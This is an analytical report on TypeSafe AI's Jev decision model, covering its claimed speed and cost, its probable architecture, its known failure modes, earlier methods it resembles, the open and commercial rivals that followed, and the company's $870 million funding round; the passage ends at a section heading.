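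In TypeSafe's own example, which the Japanese guide repeats, putting 13 questions into one request cost 11.5 to 12.2 times less than sending 13 separate requests and was 9.6 to 10 times faster. *JET* (2026), a system for scoring answers on the user's own hardware, reused the shared opening of its prompts across 541 requests and cut the work on those openings by 66%.

TypeSafe's comparisons with other models favour Jev more than independent benchmarks do. Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev and 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models. Jevals, which runs independent benchmarks, measured a median of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models. A thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the others, so the cheapest of them cost less than Jev. Jev has a very large advantage over large models that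 reason at length, but only a small one over light models that answer briefly. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidised.

### What is public about Jev's design

Almeida's announcement introduces an architecture, a "parallel sampler" that produces all the outputs in one query, and RLCD. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* adds that Jev evaluates each question in parallel and in isolation, so no answer can influence another. Neither source explains how Jev does this.

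Two days after the release, Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, tried to work it out from outside. He sent Jev about 10,000 requests, varied the length of the state and the order of the questions, and looked at how the response times and the answers changed. *Bongard* sorts his findings by how well the tests support them:

| Part of Jev | What TypeSafe states | What Hume's tests support |
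|---|---|---|
| Questions | Isolated from one another | Observed |
| State | Every question uses the same one | Jev reads it only once (suggested by response times) |
| Options | A probability for each | Options affect each other's probabilities (observed) |
| Underlying model | "New model architecture" | Left-to-right transformer, perhaps a sparse one (inferred) |
| Training | RLCD | Not testable from outside |

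Response times are indirect evidence. If Jev read the state again for each question, fifty questions on a long document should take longer than one, but a company with enough chips could run the fifty readings in parallel and hide the difference. Hume says he is least certain of his guess that the design is sparse, meaning that only part of the network works on each token. He argues for it mainly because it would suit the task.

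Other accounts contradict Hume's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, describes Jev as a bidirectional encoder and attributes this to TypeSafe. In Hume's left-to-right design, each token can draw only on earlier ones. In a bidirectional encoder, each token can draw on the whole text, so the model could interpret "connect my account" using a later statement that the connection keeps failing. Both designs can reuse a single reading of the state. The weights, the training data and the full training recipe remain private, so outsiders cannot confirm which design Jev uses.

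Outsiders can miss what a model is able to do. Jevals had described Jev as text only, but in October TypeSafe AI's *Jev* revealed that version 1.13, which everybody had been testing, could already handle images. Version 1.14 offered image input, a new "Box" question type and room for 262,000 tokens instead of about 32,000, all as experimental features. *Jev上新，会看图做决策了* (毕, 2026) reports that these features are off by default and that TypeSafe warns they aren't ready for production.

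### A valid answer can still be wrong

Almeida writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". He offers a narrower claim as easy to check, that Jev never makes a type error, meaning that it never returns something outside the list. That is true by construction. Jev can't send the Stripe ticket to a team that doesn't exist, but it can wrongly send it to sales and give that answer a probability of 90%. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, points out that "no hallucinations" is close to true by definition once a model can only return fixed labels. People who worry about hallucination are usually worried about confident false answers. In Islam's test, even among answers with a stated probability of 1.0, one in 40 was wrong.

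The list of options can itself cause errors. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so −6, −8 and −9 give the same 84%, 11% and 4% as 4, 2 and 1. If the ticket is really about a stolen password and no option covers that, the letter readout still divides 100% among the three teams. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of medical questions in which most of the models struggled to recognise that the correct answer was missing. Jevals advises developers to add an "other" option, which helps only if the model chooses it. The order of the options can also change the decision. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that shuffling the options lost many more correct decisions than repeating the question with the options in the same order. A developer who tests Jev by repeating a request will therefore overestimate its stability.

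Other errors come from having no room for intermediate steps. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested Jev on logs in which people join and leave projects. Jev made no mistakes when asked what had happened on a particular day, in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. But when asked which projects a person belonged to at the end, after 16 changes, it was right only 53% to 80% of the time. Telling Jev to work step by step made no difference, as expected of a model that can't write the steps down. It got every question right again when everyone else's entries were removed, so it could combine 16 changes but could not reliably separate them from similar records, which are common in a busy support log.

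The same paper sorted 738 real decisions by how much text a reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, needed to solve them. Jev was right on 99% of those that took Qwen fewer than 250 thinking tokens and on 50% of those that took it more than 4,000. Qwen stayed above 94%, but the comparison favors Qwen because the paper excluded questions that Qwen usually got wrong. Consistent with these results, TypeSafe advises developers to ask only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to split anything harder into separate questions whose answers their own code combines.

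Probabilities help to catch some of these errors. Yang and colleagues measured how often a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 83% for Jev's own mistakes in the logs. They then added a one-line summary to each log that left out the latest change. Jev followed the outdated summary in 61% to 100% of the cases where it could, and right answers then had a higher probability than wrong ones only 53% of the time. If the help desk attaches yesterday's note that the Stripe account is working, Jev may well call the ticket solved and give that answer a high probability. Letting Jev pass the question to a stronger model hardly helped, since it chose that option for only 3 of its 40 errors on the real decisions.

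Jev also gives no reasons that a person could check. When Willison asked it whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?", it ranked Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest without explanation. Neely thinks this removes the only audit trail. The loss is probably smaller than that, because the hint experiments found that a reasoning model's text often leaves out what changed its answer. Jev is also cheap enough that a developer can test for bias directly, by changing one detail of a ticket at a time and seeing how the probabilities change.

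The two kinds of model can also work together. In the latest version from Geuter and colleagues, if the top probability is below a set level, the original language model generates up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The decision model then processes the question again with that text attached, and the software averages the two results. This should help with some hard questions, but not the ticket with yesterday's note, because its first probability is high enough that the reasoning never starts.

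## Was the decision model new, and is it better than what came before?

Nearly every part of a decision model is older than Jev. Developers have used software to sort text into categories for decades, and researchers had already found several ways to get a probability for each option out of a language model. TypeSafe sold a combination of those parts that works on a new task without any training. Whether the combination is better than earlier methods depends on which method it is compared with, and most of the early studies left out the most similar one.

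### The ancestors

The support ticket about a failing Stripe connection has to go to the technical, billing or sales team. Fifteen years ago, as Raschka recalls in *Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), a developer would usually have counted how often each word occurred in a text and trained a simple statistical model on the counts. This method takes little computation and is often good enough, but it ignores word order, so "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" produce identical counts.

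Starting in 2018, ULMFiT, the first GPT, and BERT replaced the word counts with a pretrained language model. The developer attaches a small output layer with one score per team and trains it on past tickets. Geuter and colleagues see Jev as a descendant of this approach. But the list of teams is fixed after training, so a company that adds a fourth team has to label more tickets and train again.

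Zero-shot classification removed that step. In a version from 2019, software turns each option into a statement, such as "this message is about billing". An "entailment" model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then scores each statement. Adding a team requires only one more statement. GLiClass, from 2025, reads the text and all the labels together and scores them in a single pass, so it works like a small decision model, though it isn't called one.

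A general language model can do the same job by label-word scoring, which GPT-3 popularised in 2020. The software compares the probabilities the model assigns to "billing", "sales" and "technical" as continuations of the question. The letter readout is a tidier version of this, because each letter is a single token while option names differ in length.

Jev's yes/no question closely resembles a reranker, the part of a search system that re-sorts the results of a first, cruder search. monoT5, a reranker from 2020, judged each document separately and sorted the documents by the probability of the word "true" against "false". Constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break a required format, could already guarantee that an answer comes from the list. The idea of accepting only confident answers goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system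 should refuse to answer. FrugalGPT later applied it to language models by trying a cheap model first and passing doubtful cases to a more expensive one.

Even training models to give calibrated probabilities, the stated purpose of TypeSafe's RLCD, had precedents. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites two papers that used reinforcement learning to reward language models for well-calibrated confidence.

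### What the package added

Tang and Zheng define a decision model as one that combines three properties. The caller lists the options in the request itself, one request can hold many questions whose answers don't affect each other, and the model outputs probabilities meant for code to act on. GLiClass already accepted new labels at any time, and rerankers already produced probabilities for a program to sort by. Jev offered all of this through one interface.

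Asking many questions at once probably matters most for cost. In a study of contracts that Tang and Zheng reviewed, asking Jev for 17 labels instead of one raised the median response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds, although network delays may hide part of the difference. An open model for images was 8.9 times faster per question when it read the picture once for all 32 questions than when it answered them one by one, but it was slower with a single question. An engineer could add this technique to any label-word scorer, so it is not specific to decision models.

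The package also saves developers work. In August 2026, getting the same output from an open model meant hosting the model, writing a multiple-choice prompt, finding the right scores among those for the whole vocabulary and fitting a temperature, while Jev required one request. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM", but outsiders can't check whether anything in the underlying model is new.

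### The first 28 papers

At launch, TypeSafe claimed that Jev makes decisions 193 times faster and 444 times more cheaply than frontier language models. *Jev and LLMs* (Ibryam, 2026) reports that TypeSafe itself says these gains are at the high end of what it expects in practice. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) points out that the launch evaluations measured how often Jev agreed with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, not how often it was right. TypeSafe published no results on public benchmarks, so evidence on Jev's accuracy has to come from others.

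Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on decision models posted between 19 and 24 September, all within nine days of the launch, and 27 of them evaluated a model. Tang and Zheng read every paper and recorded what each had compared.

#### The missing baseline

To test whether the new interface improves accuracy, a researcher has to compare it with an ordinary language model from which software directly reads a score for each option. Tang and Zheng call this a label-probability baseline. Of the 27 papers, 21 had no such baseline, and it was unclear whether one more did. Any models that these papers compared with Jev wrote out their answers, usually in a structured data format. Jev could beat such a model because it has a better backbone, was trained on more suitable data or never produces a badly formatted reply.

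Five papers did include the baseline, and none found that the new interface improved accuracy by itself. Ren and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to screen phone calls for scams, once as a decision model and once to write its answer. The decision model ranked a scam above an innocent call 97.2% of the time. The other version did so 95.0% of the time when the researchers read its label probabilities instead of its written answer. Combining three decision models gave 97.4%, but even that lead over 95.0% was not statistically significant. Yu and Yao matched the backbone, data and training budget, and got 76.1% both with and without a dedicated decision head. Zhou and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and found that reading its probabilities for the options gave exactly the same answers as letting it write, except where the written reply was invalid.

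These comparisons all use open models, because nobody outside TypeSafe can replace Jev's output step with an ordinary one and measure the difference. Jev could have an advantage that its imitators lack, but the early papers contain no evidence of it.

#### Tests that everyone passes

Several papers reported that Jev was as good as a much more expensive model, but two of them used tests too short and easy to reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that makes occasional mistakes. One tested 20 scientific choices, on which Jev and five of the eleven rival configurations made no mistakes. The other used 63 contract checks, and Jev and its rivals got all of them right. A model that gets one in ten such questions wrong would still answer 20 in a row correctly 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and one that gets one in fifty wrong would pass all 63 checks 28% of the time.

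On harder tests Jev was usually behind the strongest models, and far cheaper:

| Task | Compared with | Jev behind by | Jev cheaper by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling texts for social science | Best of 19 language models on each task | 11.6 points (median F1) | 44 times |
| Deciding what a contract implies | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 points | About 37 times |
| Judging AI answers, JudgeBench | GPT-6 Astra | 14.6 points | About 280 times |
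| Judging AI answers, hard RM-Bench pairs | GPT-6 Astra | 19.8 points | About 280 times |
| Coding police reports of car crashes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.9 points (F1) | 26 to 129 times |

(The 280 comes from the fee for the whole judging study, and the crash figures use list prices.) Many customers would accept a score 5.8 points lower for a bill 37 times smaller, but few would want a judge that is 20 points worse on the difficult cases, where a judge is useful.

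#### Real savings that depend on the job

Like Jevals, these studies found savings over large models but unreliable savings over cheap ones. One research group found Jev about 70% cheaper than a DeepSeek model in one paper and 1.7 times more expensive per call in another, with a different workload. When the group stored answers to repeated requests, the typical difference in speed fell to under a millisecond. In another of its papers, on managing mobile networks, storing answers and handing one step to an ordinary scheduling program raised the Jev-based system's task completion rate from 43% to 96%. The choice of model changed the result by 3.5 to 8.4 points.

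Many of the papers let Jev handle the easy cases and send doubtful ones to a stronger model. One such system for judging AI answers scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 93.1. This works only if the stronger model is right where Jev is wrong. In a study of grading against a rubric, other language models were given the errors Jev was most confident about, and 96% of their verdicts repeated its mistake. Only one paper tried the obvious alternative of using an ordinary cheap model in Jev's place. On an outside benchmark, that version cost less than the Jev version and was no less accurate.

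The audit covers nine days, one version of Jev and hastily written papers. Tang and Zheng call it an early map. They used AI tools to extract the data and checked the figures against the papers. But the gap they identified was easy to fill, and other researchers filled it within weeks.

### An ordinary open model against Jev

Geuter and colleagues ran the comparison that most of the first papers lacked. The fine-tuned version and its untrained original both start from Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, and the software reads both through the answer letters:

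| Model | Their own test (score) | Seven public decision datasets (accuracy) | Six knowledge-heavy tests (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.1 | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 4, untrained | 79.6 | 88.4% | below 89.5% |
| Gemma 4, fine-tuned | 89.0 | 88.2% | 89.5% |

Their own test, OpenDecisions, has 2,352 questions. Half of the score is calibration. The other half is accuracy, which gives hard questions more weight and is corrected for guessing, so a model that gets 90% of yes/no questions right earns 80. Jev and the untrained Gemma both scored 71.9 on accuracy.

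"Untrained" needs a small qualification. Gemma scored 72.9 before temperature scaling and 79.6 after it, so a developer who skips this step gets a noticeably worse product. The temperature for multiple-choice questions was 6.0, which reduces a stated probability of 99.75% between two options to 73%.

#### Which part of the training helped?

Geuter and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time, using an earlier version of the recipe:

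| What they trained | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.6 |
| Only the decision head | 78.9 |
| Only the small matrices inside the network | 84.9 |
| Both | 84.4 |
| Both, starting from a Gemma that had only been pre-trained | 70.3 |

Training the decision head added nothing, either alone or together with the matrices. (The 0.5-point difference between training the matrices alone and training both is well within the margin of error.) The ordinary fine-tuning that turned Gemma into a chatbot added 14 points (last row), more than all the changes that made it a "decision model", so Gemma already had most of the skill that the label describes before those changes.

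#### How far to trust the 89.0

The lead of nearly nine points over Jev was measured on a test that the same researchers built. They also used results on that test to choose some settings, such as the length of training. One open model, Qwen3.8-27B, supplied many of the training labels and was one of three models used to check the test's answers, so the test may reward agreement with Qwen. About 28,000 of the training questions came from rerunning the programs that generated part of the test with new random numbers. The researchers removed overlapping questions and disclosed all of this in the paper.

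The JevBench leaderboard, which other people run, offers some outside support. It ranks 14 public models in nearly the same order as the test does, and the fine-tuned Gemma scored 85.9 on it to Jev's 77.1, though Gemma reasoned in text on a few of the questions. But on the seven public datasets, fine-tuning made no difference to average accuracy, and all three models finished within half a point of each other. It is therefore much safer to conclude that an ordinary model matches Jev than that a fine-tuned one beats it.

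Jev clearly leads on the knowledge-heavy tests, mostly on general exam questions and puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. TypeSafe may have started from a model with better pre-training, as OpenAI apparently did when o1 beat DeepSeek's R1 on factual questions. That advantage would come from the backbone and would help on any task with any kind of output.

Jev also outperformed an unmodified Qwen3.8-27B in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, scoring higher on 27 of 37 datasets and lower on nine. Eleven of Jev's leads were too large to be explained by the choice of questions, while none of Qwen's were. Jev's lead disappears again against fine-tuned rivals. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared Jev on 5,172 judgements with open decision models that had not been tuned on those questions. Jev was right on 88.3%, six open models came within sampling error of that, and the best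 open model reached 89.0%.

#### A much smaller model

Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of only 4 billion parameters. They numbered the options, gave the model the opening "Best answer: [" and computed the probability that each number would come next. The frozen model answered 81.4% of JevBench's 231 public questions correctly, the same as when it wrote out its answers. A competing model, fine-tuned from the same base, scored 79.7%.

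Their own fine-tuning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On a task with 77 kinds of banking query, it raised the larger model's score from 69.0% to about 75%, and that of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 22.2% to about 60%. Training only on questions about what a customer wants made the larger model worse at general knowledge. On the 231 questions, the best fine-tuned version scored 84.0%, with six more correct answers than the frozen version. Jev scored 86.6% on the same questions in tests by Geuter and colleagues, so a model this small does not quite match it.

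### Old weaknesses in the new package

If Jev-style models work like their predecessors, they should fail in the same ways. Researchers had known for years that a language model's probabilities shift with the wording and order of the options, and most known failures of decision models are of this kind.

#### Names that override definitions

Each option in a request has a name and a definition. A company that wants to escalate only refund requests from its Enterprise customers has to put that rule in the definition of "escalate". *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tested whether the models follow such definitions by swapping the names "yes" and "no" between their definitions. After the swap, Jev's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, where 50% is chance. Every answer was still a valid option, so a format check would not have caught the problem. The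 paper suggested that the restricted output step caused it.

Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found a simpler cause in open models, where they could read the code. A model family called Laya writes each option into the model's input as "name: definition". Another model, VON, writes only the definition, and its answers stayed the same whatever the options were called. When the researchers changed that one expression in Laya's code, the names stopped affecting the answers of all three Laya models. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy fell from 85% to 23% when a name contradicted its definition. They changed no weights in either experiment.

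The effect isn't peculiar to decision models, since an ordinary language model showed it at least as strongly. Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev, where the effect could have a different cause. Their check works on any model, though. It involves asking the same question twice, with different option names but the same definitions, and seeing whether the probabilities change. If they do, calling the options A and B helps. This raised accuracy by 15 points on a set of artificial tickets where only the definitions contained the rule. A high confidence score doesn't rule out the problem, because in the models they tested, confidence was misleading whenever a name and its definition disagreed.

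#### Several right answers

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested Jev and two later rivals, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One question asks which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, and tells the model to choose every passage that supports the answer. One passage gives Rubin's date of birth and another gives Sharapova's, so both are needed. Jev gave 93% to Rubin's passage and 7% to Sharapova's.

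Part of this follows from arithmetic, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and have to be split between two correct passages. But the split could be even. To test whether it is, Munot gave each model five copies of a correct option that differed only in a random identifier and their place in the list, so each copy should get 20%.

| Model | Average gap between the highest and lowest copy | How often the first copy came top |
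|---|---|---|
| Jev | 17 to 26 points | 10% to 66% |
| Liquid d1 | 37 to 77 points | 97% to 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 51 to 79 points | 76% to 98% |

(The ranges cover three datasets.) Jev was the most even of the three, but still far from even. TypeSafe's documentation gives an example of a program that selects every option above 25%. In these tests the best cut-off was between 2% and 8%, and even then a program found exactly the right set of options in only 34% to 64% of cases. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option did worse in eight of nine comparisons.

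#### Longer lists

Adding a legal team to the options for a ticket should not change the odds between technical and billing. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) measured this effect on borderline questions. One extra option typically changed Jev's odds between the existing ones by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, compared with 2 to 3 for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model scored by the probabilities of the option names. The odds barely changed for an open model that scores each option separately, but its accuracy fell fastest as the list grew, from 74.7% to 57.8%, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. Jev seems to offer a good compromise between stable odds and accuracy, although it may do better than the ordinary model only because it is larger.

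The order of a long list causes more trouble for ordinary models. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) read answers from eleven open models without training them. On two tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed about a third of the answers. Moving every option through every position and averaging the results cut that to 14% and 18%, and raised accuracy by about 7 and 6 points. This takes 20 readings instead of one, although the software can reuse the shared text. A developer with three options can ignore the problem, but one with 20 may have to pay for extra computing when replacing Jev with a free model.

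#### No room to work things out

The single-pass limit that Yang and colleagues found in Jev applies to the whole class of models. Jev was right on 97.5% of the real decisions that Qwen3.8-27B could get right in one pass, and on 74% of the rest. Every open model had a similar gap, between 21 and 38 points, and Jev's was among the smallest. Starting from a backbone that had learned to reason did not help. One decision model scored 87.4% with such a backbone and 87.2% without it. The learned reasoning seems to work only when the model writes text.

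Letting these models write out their reasoning does improve their scores. On JevBench's public questions, Li and Wagle's frozen small model rose from 81.4% to 94.8% when it was given a limited budget of reasoning tokens. The fine-tuned Gemma's score rose from 89.0 to 94.1 when it reasoned on half of the questions, but its average time per decision rose from 58 milliseconds to about two seconds.

### "Just a classifier"?

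Raschka, who has written about text classification since 2014, first thought he could "easily build" Jev himself. Within days he had changed his mind because it worked "better than I thought". He now says that Jev is essentially a text classifier, but not "just" one. For a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples, he doubts that Jev will beat a classifier built for the purpose. The studies in the audit mostly support this. Small fine-tuned classifiers were faster than an open decision model at spotting scam calls and not significantly worse. A large language model can make all of Jev's decisions and do much else, but it is slower and more expensive. Raschka thinks Jev has an advantage between the two because it is general enough to take on a new task from a description and cheap enough to use everywhere.

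The price can make new uses worthwhile, as paddo found with a queue of 9,081 uncertain product matches that human reviewers were never going to clear. Jev went through it in 13 minutes for 32 cents. A person spending ten seconds on each match would have taken 25 hours. About a fifth of the matches were good enough to publish. There were too few human verdicts for this to be much of an accuracy test, but the realistic alternative was leaving the queue alone.

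The price doesn't depend on anything only TypeSafe can do, which weakens this defence. Li and Wagle put the cost of running an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model at $0.046 per million input tokens, against Jev's $0.042. Jev is somewhat more accurate than models of that size on JevBench's public questions, but in the social-science study, two of the six open-weight models in its price range did better. Jev's probabilities in that study were better calibrated than the confidence that most language models state in words, but with a single fitted temperature, some cheap models were better calibrated than Jev.

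It is fair to call Jev "just a classifier" in response to the claim that it is a new kind of model, but this is a weak criticism of the product. Most of the early studies compared Jev with models that write out their answers. That is the wrong baseline for deciding whether the interface caused the gain, but it is closer to the right one for customers whose software already uses such models. For them, Jev was faster and usually cheaper, even though the closest alternative, asking an ordinary language model for a single answer letter, had been possible for years. Gemma, for example, puts 99.99% of its next-token probability on the answer letters when a prompt asks for one, without any training to do so.

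## How fast were decision models copied, and who gained?

Developers could already get most of what Jev does from a free model and a prompt that asks for a one-letter answer, so TypeSafe never had much of a head start. Open copies appeared within a week, and OpenAI and Microsoft were selling competing products within a month.

| Days after launch | Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 September | TypeSafe opens Jev to early users |
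| 6 | 21 September | Open copies and a public leaderboard already exist |
| 14 | 29 September | OpenAI announces its Decisions API |
| 21 | 6 October | OpenAI releases it as a public beta |
| 24 | 9 October | Microsoft releases Microsoft-Decision-1, and TypeSafe announces that it has raised $870 million |
| 37 | 22 October | OpenAI makes its API generally available, and Microsoft starts selling it too |
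| 64 | 18 November | Microsoft introduces Microsoft-Decision-1.1 |

Reasoning models took longer to copy than decision models. Qwen released its first imitation of o1 eleven weeks after o1 came out, and an open-weight model matched o1 in mathematics after about 130 days.

### The rivals

The first copies came from independent developers. Willison described "a flurry of projects" that tried to build something like Jev on open-weight models. One of them, Kev, consists of three models built on Qwen 3.5, with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Anyone who runs Kev on their own hardware pays no fee per token.

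OpenAI's Decisions API (an API lets one program send requests to another) runs on GPT-6 Luna, a small model the company was already selling. *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, put the response time at about 150 milliseconds and named Jev as the main competitor. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the API is up to 10 times faster than Luna through the company's ordinary interface. Since both are based on Luna, most of the extra speed presumably comes from how OpenAI runs the model.

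*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a vice-president of Box, an early customer that stores and manages companies' documents. He said the new API picked the next step for insurance certificates about five times faster than the ordinary interface, and just as accurately. Box tested only 30 cases, so one extra mistake would have lowered the score by more than three percentage points.

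According to *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), Microsoft took Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the same family and size as the largest Kev, and trained it further to score a fixed list of options in one pass. Microsoft also planned to move the product to other backbones soon, including its own and OpenAI's. The name and request format would stay the same.

Microsoft reported that its model had the highest accuracy in its own comparison, which covered 36 benchmarks and nearly 150,000 questions excluded from training. It also reported the fastest responses, 4.5 times quicker than the runner-up, Quyet-1.0-Large, and 35 times quicker than GPT-6 Sol. With that many questions, the accuracy result is unlikely to be due to chance, but Microsoft chose the benchmarks and the competitors. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft also began offering OpenAI's rival product to its cloud customers (*Azure OpenAI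 Decisions API*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.1 of its own model within six weeks of the first version.

#### Prices and promises

TypeSafe's Jev costs 4.2 cents per million input tokens and OpenAI's Decisions API costs 10 cents (Willison, 2026, *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*). Neither company charges for output. A company that sorts a million support tickets of 2,000 tokens each would pay OpenAI $200 and TypeSafe $84. Many companies would spend more than the $116 difference on approving a new supplier.

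The three companies make different promises about their probabilities. Microsoft says that its scores are calibrated. OpenAI describes a yes/no answer as an estimate of the probability that a condition is true. Almeida also promises calibration, but explains it as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is weaker than the usual definition. A model that is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 99%, and 60% of the time when it is 90%, would meet Almeida's definition but be badly overconfident.

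### Why three weeks was enough

OpenAI hid o1's training method, so its rivals had to work out that a fairly simple kind of reinforcement learning was enough, and then pay for the training. TypeSafe also hid its method, but this protected it much less because rivals could produce the same kind of output with other methods.

A rival needed a capable backbone, and Alibaba and Google had published several that anyone could download. It also needed a readout, such as the scores a model gives to answer letters, which developers had been able to read for years. Further training was optional and took little compute by the standards of reasoning models such as R1-Zero, which wrote millions of long attempts during training. A decision model can learn from an example by reading the text once and comparing its probabilities with the correct answer, without writing anything.

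Jev's interface was also fully visible. Users see its entire output, a handful of numbers, whereas o1 users saw only a summary of its chain of thought. TypeSafe's documentation defines the three question types, and OpenAI offers the same three under the names "predicate", "choice" and "score". Willison called the two interfaces "*very* similar". He asked GPT-6 Astra to read OpenAI's documentation and write an equivalent of his existing Jev plugin for the new API, and he published it on the day of OpenAI's release.

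The law also offers little protection for a request format. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use. If a developer can add a second supplier in an evening, a customer can switch to that supplier almost as easily.

### JevBench

JevBench, a leaderboard for "Jev-class decision models", appeared less than a week after the launch. Sociologists call such tools "market devices", which make products comparable and so help create a market for them. A developer with no customers or reputation could publish a score next to Jev's. TypeSafe also benefited, because everyone who posted a result was presenting their model as an alternative to Jev.

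A leaderboard also influences what people build. Geuter and colleagues probably adjusted their yes/no answers to suit one of JevBench's rules.

Luck also affects JevBench scores a lot, because the public set has only 231 questions. A model that is right 85% of the time would usually score between 80% and 90% on a set that size. Jev's 86.6% and the 81.4% of an untrained model with 4 billion parameters both fall in that range. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise than this range suggests, but a lead of one or two points means very little.

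### Requests, tokens and money

Many developers tried Jev immediately. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that gives developers access to many companies' models. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that nearly 13% of the gateway's paying teams used Jev in its first 24 hours. That was twice the share for the GPT-5.6 family and more than six times the share for Claude Fable 5.1.

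The figure counts teams, not usage, and trying Jev costs a fraction of a cent. Vercel's customers are also mostly software developers, who try new tools sooner than most companies. Vercel wrote that the next test was whether adoption would last.

Early use of AI models often doesn't last. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports Vercel data from November in which models have a half-life of six weeks. If Jev followed that pattern, half of its early use would have gone by the end of October and three-quarters by 8 December. Some of this turnover is presumably customers moving to a newer version from the same company, which would not hurt TypeSafe.

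Even when use is real and lasting, the number of requests exaggerates how much money is involved. OpenRouter, another service that connects developers to many models, published a full year of figures in *State of AI 2026* (2026). In November, accounts that behaved like software agents made 21% of requests but used 79% of tokens and accounted for 54% of spending. In October, their average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for accounts that behaved like people.

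Decision models sit at the extreme end of this, since their requests are short, the price per token is low and the output is free. Suppose that a company sends 1,000 requests, a quarter of them to Jev. The Jev requests have 1,000 tokens each. The others have 3,500 tokens each and cost 41 cents per million, the average that human-like accounts paid on OpenRouter in one week of November:

| | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Cost | Share of spending |
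|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 25% | 9% | 1 cent | 1% |
| Ordinary language models | 75% | 91% | $1.08 | 99% |

If the other requests came from agents, which paid 12 cents per million tokens that week, Jev's share of spending would be about 0.1%.

Some uses of a decision model also produce many requests for one task. Willison tried Jev for search, where a crude first search finds 100 candidates and Jev scores each for relevance. If the software sends the candidates separately, one search counts as 100 requests, while a chatbot answering the same question would count as one.

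### The $870 million round

On 9 October, 24 days after releasing its first product, TypeSafe announced that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round, and Sequoia Capital and the existing investor DCVC joined it. The sum is 17 times what Inception raised in 2025 for diffusion language models.

Investors had been competing to fund TypeSafe. During the talks, The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* reported that the company was discussing a round of $1 billion or more and that unnamed investors had come forward with offers. Investors may copy one another in these conditions, though nobody outside the firms knows what their own due diligence had found.

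A claim about Jev's adoption became firmer as it spread. TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) says that "a third of the Fortune 500 are getting their Jev on", which could mean anything from a company-wide system to one engineer with an account. *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), published the same day, says that about a third of the Fortune 500 had "already" adopted the model.

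#### The case for investing

The optimistic case depends mainly on agents. An agent working through a long task has to choose the next tool, judge whether a step succeeded and decide when to ask a person. OpenAI and Microsoft both give this as the reason for selling a decision API. Speed matters because the decisions come one after another. Over 20 steps, waiting 100 milliseconds for each decision adds two seconds, while waiting three seconds adds a minute. On OpenRouter, agents' share of all tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, so the number of such decisions has probably grown very quickly.

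If we ignore later dilution and the years of waiting, a one in ten chance that the company becomes worth $75 billion would justify the price. OpenAI and Microsoft entering the market can also count in TypeSafe's favour, since neither would build a product if it thought there was no market for it.

#### The case against

The sceptical case is that the same two companies already have the customers, and that each needed less than a month to produce a rival. TypeSafe also earns very little on each decision. At 4.2 cents per million tokens, it would need to process about 2.4 quadrillion tokens to bring in $100 million, one seventy-fifth of its valuation. OpenRouter handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens across all its models from December 2025 to November 2026.

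Growth in token use makes that target less implausible. OpenRouter's traffic reached 250 trillion tokens a week in late November, and 2.4 quadrillion would take about ten weeks at that rate. But the average price per token on OpenRouter fell 84% between early January and late November, and Almeida expects Jev's price to fall too. TypeSafe could earn more from contracts with large companies than from tokens, and it says it will add the features that businesses have asked for.

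### Who gained, and what TypeSafe can defend

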